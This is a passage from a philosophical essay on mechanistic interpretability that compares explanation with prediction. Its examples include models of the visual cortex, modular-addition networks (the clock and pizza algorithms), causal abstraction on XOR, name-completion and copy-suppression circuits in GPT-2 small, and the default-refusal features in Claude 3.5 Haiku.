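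Wang and colleagues' model is little help in predicting how changing one neuron would affect others. Its predicted neurons all receive their signals from the shared core and have no connections to each other, so deleting one leaves the rest unchanged. In a real cortex, silencing a neuron can affect its neighbours. The fitted weights do contain some information about anatomy, since Wang and colleagues could use them to identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. This shows that a neuron's responses are related to its type, but not how the neuron affects other cells.

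Craver's claim therefore holds for controlling a system by changing its parts, but seems too strong for controlling it through its input. An experimenter may need only a good predictive model to drive a healthy neuron with an image, but predicting the effect of a stroke or a drug requires some knowledge of what the damaged or blocked parts were doing.

### Experiments that could distinguish explanation from prediction

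It would be useful to test images for which good models make different predictions. The program that designs images to drive a neuron can find them by adjusting the pixels to make two networks' predictions as different as possible. If one network relies on shape and the other on texture, the program should find images like the cat with an elephant's skin. Recording from neurons in V4 and IT would then show which network is closer to the brain, even if both scored equally well on photographs. This would rule out some models, but it could not distinguish the inhibitory brain from the excitatory network in the example above, because their predictions are the same for every image.

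Another approach is to put brain activity into a network. If V4 corresponds to a middle layer, then the remaining layers should still be able to categorise the image when that layer's activity is replaced with activity translated from V4 recordings. Colaço and colleagues report that Sexton and Love tried something similar in 2022. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's categorisation only when they mapped it to a high layer. This is evidence against a simple match between successive layers and successive visual areas. Separate prediction scores for each area could not have revealed it.

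Matched lesions would test the dependencies more directly. Experimenters would temporarily silence part of V4 in a monkey, remove the corresponding activity from a network, and compare which images each got wrong. Comparing only the total number of errors would be too easy a test, because almost any damage makes a system worse. Experimenters should also specify the network's lesion before seeing the monkey's results, because they could probably find one that fitted those results if they tried enough lesions.

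In 2023, *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* used a network trained to classify objects as a model of the ventral stream, to reconcile conflicting results from human and macaque lesions. One layer predicted V4 with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.95, and another predicted IT with a correlation of 0.88. These scores support using the network to estimate what information the ventral stream makes available, but they are not evidence that damaging a layer would have the same effects as damaging the matching area.

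The linear map makes it difficult to find a lesion in the network that matches silencing a single neuron. Suppose the network predicts neuron A's response as u₁ and neuron B's as 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂. Silencing A in the animal removes A's signals but may leave B's response largely intact. Setting u₁ to zero in the network removes A's predicted response and part of B's. Experimenters would do better to silence a larger group of neurons, or to use networks in which single units match single neurons.

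Experimenters could also silence only the inhibitory cells in an area and record how responses to each image change downstream. There is no obvious way to do the same in a network whose units mix excitation and inhibition, however well it predicts the intact brain. Modellers would first have to build networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, and then predict which neurons would fire more without that inhibition.

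## Modular addition: networks with the same outputs and different workings

Researchers who study an artificial network can read every connection and its weight, calculate the exact output for any input, and change one activation without touching the rest. Neuroscientists have no complete list of the connections in a monkey's visual cortex, let alone of their strengths. Yet hardly anyone would say that a file of weights explains how a network does its task. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but would still have to work out how larger systems behave.

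This is awkward for mechanists, because the weights describe all of the network's parts, what each one does and how they connect. If adding detail always improved an explanation, no explanation could be better than the file of weights. Networks that add numbers are useful for studying what the file leaves out, because they are small, their task is simple, and researchers have found more than one way they might do it.

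### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Researchers often look first for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, and then ask what each part computes.

They test their answers mainly by two kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Zero and the average can have different effects, since the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero from that component. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In the three-unit network described earlier, B = max(0, 1 − A) and C = max(0, 1 − B). When A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0. If we copy in B's value from a run in which A is 1, B becomes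 0 and C becomes 1, as they would if A were changed to 1. A's whole effect on C therefore passes through B.

Both methods are interventions in Woodward's sense, and more precise than the T286A mutation, which changed CaMKII's activity and its binding at once.

### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 12 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. On a clock, for example, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest correctly.

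The network first turns each number into a list of 128 values, called its embedding. A step called attention combines the embeddings of the two numbers, a and b, and a layer of 512 units processes the result. The network then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding places the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. On one circle, the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, determines how far apart consecutive numbers are. Adding a and b then means adding two angles, for which there are standard identities:

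cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The attention step and the 512 units together calculate the right-hand sides. To score a possible answer c, the network uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But on any single circle, a wrong answer lies right next to the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the circles count equally, the right answer totals 5, while the answer that is 8 too high totals only about 1.4 because its scores on two of the circles are negative.

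A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and 433 of the 512 units responded mainly to a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error used in training. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

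That last result supports the account, but the account describes a network that performs slightly better than the real one. The leftover frequencies are part of what the real network computes, even though they harm its performance. Leaving them out is an idealisation, like treating a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder.

The algorithm also helped to explain grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples late in training. The network memorised its training pairs early on but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly improved. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the five frequencies did on their own and found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came as the network shed what it had memorised. Someone who recorded only the outputs would have missed the circuit's gradual formation. But Nanda and colleagues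 had no general way to predict when such an improvement would occur.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained networks to add modulo 59. One, Model B, had ordinary attention. In another, Model A, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight.

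The clock algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Ordinary attention can do this because the weight it gives each number depends on the numbers. Fixed attention can only add the two embeddings. Model A still learned to answer every pair correctly, and Zhong and colleagues worked out how.

Adding the two embeddings and halving the result gives the midpoint between a and b. By another standard identity, its coordinates are

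cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in brackets depends only on the sum, and the factor in front depends only on the difference. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the difference determines where on that line each midpoint falls. These lines divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the pizza.

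The network still has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. Two units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). One of the two is always silent, and the sum would be wrong if it were not, so a unit's silence can be as much a part of the algorithm as another unit's activity.

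On one circle, the logits for a possible answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of the modulus, so the second cosine is 1. The clock's logit is then always 1, but the pizza's still depends on the difference between a and b. The table shows both logits for addition modulo 12 with k = 1.

| Sum | Difference between the inputs | Clock logit for the right answer | Pizza logit for the right answer |
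|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 9 + 4 = 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The factor shrinks all the logits by the same proportion, so the right answer stays ahead but by less and less. The pizza algorithm fails completely in the last row because nine and three are opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which is also the midpoint of eight and two, a pair with a different sum.

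When the modulus is odd, such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some pairs come close. Model A compensated for this by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with only its main circle and 91.4% of the time with its three main circles. Model B needed only three circles to answer everything correctly.

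### Telling the two apart

Model A and Model B give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues had to examine the logits and the networks' internals to tell them apart. They first measured how much the correct logit varied among pairs of inputs with the same difference, and divided this by how much it varied across all pairs. If the difference doesn't matter, the ratio should be close to 1. It was 0.85 in Model B but only 0.17 in Model A, as one would expect if Model A used the pizza algorithm.

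They also calculated how each logit would respond to a small change in the embedding of a or of b. In a network that uses only the midpoint, the two responses should be identical. In the clock algorithm, the response to a change in a depends on b, and vice versa, so the two responses usually differ. The average similarity between the responses was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B.

Comparing the formulas with the logits did not clearly show which algorithm a network used. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of Model A's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits. The clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained 75%, which would be an excellent score for a model of the visual cortex. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used artificial logits that followed one algorithm exactly, and found that the terms for the other algorithm explained 81%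 of the variance. A more informative measure was how much more variance the pizza terms explained once the clock terms were in the equation. They added 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza logits, and at most 0.12 points for any of the trained networks in that study.

Zhong and colleagues also explained why a network learns one algorithm and not the other. They trained many networks with attention between Model A's and Model B's, and found that the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention was allowed to vary more. Wider networks switched only when attention could vary more than in narrower ones. Networks with intermediate attention may use the clock algorithm on some of their circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

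Some networks did neither. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of the other solutions.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two forms of a single, more abstract algorithm. Their idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one break a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so a sum modulo 91 can be found from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the answer must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 has both.

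A prime modulus can't be split up in this way, but a network can do something similar with one. In a network that adds modulo 66, a unit's activation might depend on cos(2π·11a/66). Numbers six apart have the same cosine, so the unit in effect sorts numbers by their remainder on division by 6. If the modulus is 67, a prime, numbers six apart are about 5 degrees apart on the circle. The unit still responds to them similarly, and McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different approximate coset, and only the right answer belongs to all of them.

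This account shows how a network can work with only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others, and in most of the designs they trained, the number grew at about that rate. But networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, and they don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number. With a modulus of 66, the networks were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

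The difference between clock and pizza still matters for some questions, as with Craver and Kaplan's contrasts. The abstract algorithm explains why both networks give the right answer rather than a wrong one. It can't explain why Model A is less confident on nearly opposite pairs than on close ones, because the two networks share the algorithm but differ in this respect.

A later paper by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that trained networks don't use the clock at all. The team downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock and examined the inputs to a group of its units that shared a frequency. A clock should place all pairs with the same sum at one point on the rim of a circle. They found points spread over a disc, as in a pizza. They also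 report that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always distinguishes networks with ordinary attention from those with fixed attention.

The disc is good evidence that the clock is at best an incomplete description of such networks. But in a statistical comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the two designs differ very strongly in how similarly they respond to changes in a and to changes in b. They also found a few units in networks with ordinary attention that respond to the sum of the two angles, as in a clock. The most likely conclusion is that these networks mostly add and partly multiply. The question is still open, even though both groups could read every weight.

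### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A clock account of Model A is behaviourally faithful because it always gives the right answer. It is not explanatorily faithful, because after the attention step the clock has a point on the rim of the circle, whereas Model A has a midpoint inside it.

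Behavioural faithfulness can be more or less strict, depending on what counts as an output. Model A and Model B give the same answers but different logits, so some of the evidence that separated them was behavioural. Finer measurements of output won't always separate two systems, though. The imaginary brain and network described earlier, one of which worked by disinhibition, agreed exactly on every image, so only an intervention on the middle part could distinguish them.

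Explanatory faithfulness is close to the mapping requirement of Kaplan and Craver, and it raises a similar problem. The clock algorithm has a handful of variables, but the layer that carries it out has 512 activations. To say that they match, someone has to specify which activations correspond to which variable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network's behaviour has a single ideal explanation for real explanations to match. Other researchers have found that the usual tests do not identify a single explanation.

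### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could check every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. For each circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and tested whether the circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits that did.

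They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning its units logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement each one. They found 159 matches that passed the standard causal test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

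Larger networks had more interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the trained networks had only one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

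The problem is less serious than these numbers make it look, for two reasons. First, XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong interpretation can easily fit them all, whereas an account of Nanda and colleagues' network must fit 12,769 pairs of inputs. Second, the test for circuits is weak. A circuit that still computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed *could* have produced the behaviour, but the intact network may rely on a different one. In the vocabulary of mechanism, many of the 85 circuits are how-possibly models. Some may also be backups for each other, in which case they don't conflict.

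The problem does occur in practice, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes two teams that studied networks trained on the same task, combining rearrangements of a list, and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. According to McCracken and colleagues, one team thought the networks represented each rearrangement by something like a rotation, and the other found that the networks sorted them into cosets.

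Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between such rival explanations partly by how simple they are and how hard they are to change without worsening their fit or making them more complicated. This is reasonable advice, but Méloux and colleagues report that several explanations of XOR remained even when they preferred the smallest circuits. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

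One could also accept that there are many explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. This gives up the distinction Craver wanted to draw between explanation and prediction. On this view, the images that controlled neurons in V4 would count as a success for explanation as well as for prediction, even though the network that produced them may have worked quite differently from the monkey's brain.

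### Causal abstraction

The standard causal test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and others have developed for neural networks. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this works. Let the inputs A and B be 0 or 1, and let

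h₁ = max(0, A + B)

h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

This network computes XOR if outputs above one half count as 1 and all others as 0. The first step is to write down a candidate algorithm, in which P is 1 if at least one input is 1, Q is 1 if both are, and the answer is 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. The second step is to map the network onto the algorithm by supposing that P is 1 whenever h₁ is above zero and Q is 1 whenever h₂ is above zero.

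The third step is to intervene on both. We run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, for which P = 1, Q = 0 and the answer is 1. We then replace Q with the value it has when both inputs are 1. In the algorithm, Q becomes 1 and the answer changes to 0. In the network, the same replacement changes h₂ from 0 to 1, and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0, so the two agree. The last step is to repeat this for every variable and every pair of inputs. The percentage of cases in which the answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, which is 100% here.

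A different algorithm sets R to 1 if only the first input is 1, sets S to 1 if only the second is, and outputs 1 if R or S is 1. It gives the right answer for every input, but it can't describe the hidden layer of this network. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the hidden units carry no information about which input was 1, and nothing in them could correspond to R as opposed to S.

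Researchers can therefore use causal abstraction to reject an algorithm even if its outputs always match the network's. The method also improves on comparing activations, as researchers usually do with the visual cortex, because it tests whether one step depends on another as the algorithm implies. Experimenters can't yet do this with a monkey, because they would have to set groups of neurons to exact values recorded at another time.

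Copying activations from one run into another may also put the network in a state that it never reaches normally. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about whether some methods change a network's output through pathways that are normally inactive. If they do, the intervention controls the output without showing how the network usually produces it. Defenders of one such method replied partly that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network, which is the pragmatic view.

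### Maps that do the computing

A more general objection concerns the map between activations and variables. In the XOR example, the map depended only on whether a number was above zero. Most researchers use only linear maps, which treat a variable as a direction in the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, maps of unlimited complexity can match any algorithm perfectly to any network.

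One of their assumptions is that each layer responds differently to every input. The XOR network violates it, which is why the second algorithm failed there, but large networks rarely respond identically to two different inputs. If a layer keeps every input distinct, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activations and compute R and S from it. When someone intervenes on R, the map can supply activations that produce the required answer. The interventions then have matching effects, but only because the map does the computation.

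Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They fitted complex maps between language models with random weights and an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, even though the models had not been trained and could not do the task.

Requiring the maps to be linear would exclude the worst cases, but it assumes that networks store information as directions, and a network might not. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be, and that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information.

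Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that under a loose enough definition, any ordinary object, such as a rock, carries out every simple computation, because one can always pair the object's successive states with the steps of a program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, connects this older debate with current work on networks. They defend causal abstraction as an account of what it is for a system to carry out a computation, and argue that the remaining questions are best approached by considering generalisation and prediction. On this approach, we should judge a map by whether it helps us predict what the network will do in cases that nobody used to construct it. Pairing a rock's past states with a program fails this test because it doesn't help us predict what the rock will do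 next.

This is a good reply to Putnam, and it excludes maps that memorise the right matches. It may not exclude a map that has itself learned to do the task, since such a map could also succeed on new inputs. Researchers can guard against this by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network, as Sutter and colleagues did. If the score is just as high there, it provides no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The XOR map passes a similar check, because checking whether h₂ is above zero does not itself compute XOR, so the network must be doing the rest of the computation.

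### How far the neuroscientists' distinction carries over

Craver's practical argument for mechanisms relied on the fact that hardly anybody has a complete table of a system's behaviour. People who study small networks almost have one, since they can list all 12,769 answers of a network that adds modulo 113 and delete any unit to see what changes. Knowing the algorithm therefore helps them much less in predicting outputs.

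Researchers can't try every experiment on a network. There are more ways to delete some of 512 units than atoms in the observable universe, and most of those experiments would be a waste of time. The clock account led Nanda and colleagues to test five frequencies and track them through training. The pizza account explains why Model A has trouble with nearly opposite pairs, and someone who knew the formula could have predicted this before running the network. So explaining still differs from predicting, although here an explanation is useful mainly because it shows researchers what to look for.

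The file of weights is harder for mechanists to deal with. It meets Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement as well as anything could, because every variable in it corresponds to a part of the network and every dependency corresponds to a real dependency between those parts. Craver and Kaplan separate explanation from understanding, so they could say that the file explains the network but people fail to understand it. On that view, Nanda and colleagues had an explanation before they started and discovered a way to understand it. It seems more natural to say, with Levy, that the researchers explained how the network adds by leaving out nearly everything about the individual weights.

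Evidence also plays a different role in the two fields. Two accounts of CaMKII persisted because nobody had a drug that could distinguish them, and a better drug largely settled the question. Experiments on networks are easy to run and exact, and the remaining disagreements are often about which descriptions of the same activations to allow. Evidence still rules out many accounts. Nobody now defends the clock as an account of Model A, and no map can match the second XOR algorithm to a hidden layer that has lost the information the algorithm needs.

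Results from small networks may also fail to apply to large ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They found that when the model works out which month comes six months after August, it uses the same base-10 mechanism that it uses for ordinary sums, not the circle with twelve positions that one might have expected. We could not have learned this from the model's correct answers about months. Given this finding, counting months no longer looks like a separate skill. If the shared mechanism fails on some kind of sum, we should expect the model to make related mistakes about months, weekdays and times of day.

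## Suppression and inactive features in language models

A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list all its inputs and outputs as one can for a network that adds numbers modulo 113. Researchers usually study how the model completes one narrow kind of sentence. In several of these studies, the model gives the right answer partly because some of its components suppress others. Suppressed components are easy to leave out of an explanation, and components that stay inactive until others fail can make ablation misleading.

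A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. For each token in the text, it keeps a running total of activations, and every layer adds to this total. Each attention layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to one, and adds information from each token in proportion to its share. The attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of units that process each token separately. A unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to translate the units' activations into a much larger number of learned features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

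### A circuit that completes a sentence with a name

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this form, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

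*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task. The figures probably differ because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, whereas a model can also fail by preferring some other word. Their circuit therefore explains why the model favours "Mary" over "John", but not why it produces a name at all.

The circuit's 26 heads together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found it by working backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's output with its output for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name.

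Three heads near the end of the network, the name movers, attend to a name and raise its logit. On average, they give 59% of their attention to "Mary" because of four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). When Wang and colleagues replaced the signals from these four heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

This is a form of double prevention. The scores for "John" keep down the share of attention that "Mary" receives, and the S-inhibition heads lower those scores. This works because attention shares must add up to one. A head gives each token a score s, and the token's share is proportional to e^s. Suppose "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" have a score of 2 and the other words get almost no attention. Each name then receives about a third of the attention. If the S-inhibition heads lower the scores for both occurrences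 of "John" to 0, the share for "Mary" rises to e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%, although its score is still 2.

"Inhibit" is only partly a filler term here. Wang and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name occurred twice and a stronger one about where it first occurred. But they did not find out why these heads attend to the words they do.

Knowing the circuit helped Wang and colleagues find sentences on which the model fails. If the model rules out "John" because the name occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing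 the circuit.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend mostly to "Mary", the right answer, but they lower its logit. The effect is too weak to change which name the model predicts. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads reduce the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake.

A circuit can match the model's outputs without these two heads. When Wang and colleagues ran their full circuit alone, the gap between the names differed from the whole model's by 0.46, or 13%. In a simpler circuit with no negative heads, the gap was within 0.1 of the whole model's. Leaving out the heads that oppose the right answer therefore did not reduce behavioural faithfulness, even though they are active in the real model and affect every answer.

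They therefore added a stricter test, called completeness. If a circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the model should leave the two performing about equally well. The full circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random or removed in whole groups, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09. The circuit is a detailed mechanism sketch, but it has gaps that would not be found by checking only whether it matches the model's normal behaviour.

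### Copy suppression

The heads that oppose the right answer in sentences about Mary and John may help the model on other text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, L10H7, on ordinary text from the web. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love" as the next word. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so "war" becomes more likely even if its own logit does not change.

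They checked this account against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. The head is also set up to attend to whichever earlier token the model is about to predict.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's whole contribution with an average and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored only the part that lowers the logits of strongly predicted tokens already in the text. If the head did nothing but copy suppression, the predictions would have returned to normal. Instead, 23.1% of the change remained, so they say copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect.

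This explains why L10H7 makes the model less likely to predict "Mary". The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head suppresses it as it would suppress a second "love". Someone who studied only sentences about names might conclude that the head is specialised for names.

McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. Removing the direct effect of L10H7 changes the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits the guess about heavily penalized mistakes. They add that this effect could be incidental, and that the head may instead counteract crude copying in earlier layers.

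### Why removing a working part can change little

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the gap between the names shrank by only 5%, because other heads had begun to supply the right name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads with the largest effect after the knockout and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight closely resemble the ordinary name movers. The other four behave differently in the intact model, and one normally copies "John".

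The model also compensates through reduced suppression. The negative heads suppress "Mary" only because the name movers predict it, so removing the name movers leaves the negative heads with nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that they account for 39% of the compensation in this case. Backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name after the name movers are removed, because the name movers' copying normally reduces that attention.

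A toy example shows how the two effects can hide a component's importance. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to Mary's logit. A negative head subtracts half of whatever the name mover adds, and a backup head adds half of whatever is missing from the usual 4.

| | Name mover | Negative head | Backup head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Name mover removed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
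| Name mover removed, other heads held fixed | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Removing the name mover leaves the total at 2, so someone relying on ablation alone would conclude that the name mover did nothing, although it supplied all the support for "Mary" in the intact network.

In large models, later layers also compensate when an earlier layer is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the preferred answer's logit with the total effect of removing the layer. For most layers and prompts the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removal might also break later layers. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers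 made up for about 70% of the loss.

The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In the original examples, removing an attention layer made a later one contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less, much as the negative heads in GPT-2 small do when the name movers are removed.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because their model compensated despite being trained without dropout. They showed that dropout isn't necessary, but it could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small.

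### Pre-empted causes

Backup heads are examples of what philosophers call pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect and so stops another from producing it. Suppose a hospital has a generator that starts whenever the mains supply fails. When the mains is working, it powers the lights. But the lights would be on even without the mains, so the simple test of asking what would have happened otherwise wrongly implies that the mains isn't powering them.

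An interventionist can reply that the test for a direct cause holds everything else fixed, so the generator should stay off and cutting the mains puts the lights out. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect is measured in the same way, and the last row of the table applies it to the toy network. With the other heads held at their normal values, removing the name mover lowers the total from 2 to −2, so its direct effect is the full 4.

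Holding variables fixed is much easier in a network than in an animal. Mice born with a GluN2B that can't bind CaMKII still have LTP, but researchers can't hold fixed whatever compensated for the change because they haven't identified it yet. In a network, they can record every activation in the normal run and restore any of them while removing a component.

Holding everything else fixed has a drawback. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend. If a researcher removes the S-inhibition heads but restores the name movers' normal activations, this effect disappears and the S-inhibition heads look unimportant. To measure their effect, she has to let the name movers respond and hold only the backups fixed, so she needs to know in advance which heads are backups.

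Holding a backup at its normal value also fails to reveal a component's effect if the backup was already active. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits, either of which can produce the right answer alone. Removing one changes nothing while the other keeps its normal value. To discover that the first circuit can produce the answer, one must also remove the second. Their completeness test does this by removing many combinations of heads.

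McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the output, the one that works in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality might help. In cases of pre-emption, the answer seems simpler than that. The original component produced the output in the intact run, and the backups produced it after the ablation. Control is a separate question, because someone who wants to stop a model from doing something cares about the total effect of removing a component. Removing only the original will not be enough if a backup can take over.

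### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or make up an answer when they lack the information to give a correct one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigates what prevents this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model, it apologised and replied that it could not find a record of him. When they instead gave it a sentence to complete, without the usual user and assistant format, it answered "Pickleball".

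The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features. These are active by default because features that respond to the format of a conversation with an assistant activate them directly. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, activate them further.

When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for him activate a group of "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" and "unfamiliar name" features, and the model answers "Basketball". Recognising Jordan thus prevents a refusal that would have prevented an answer. Features linked to Jordan, and others that favour naming any sport, support the answer "Basketball". Suppressing the refusal only allows the model to give it, just as removing magnesium from an NMDA receptor allows calcium through but does not drive it.

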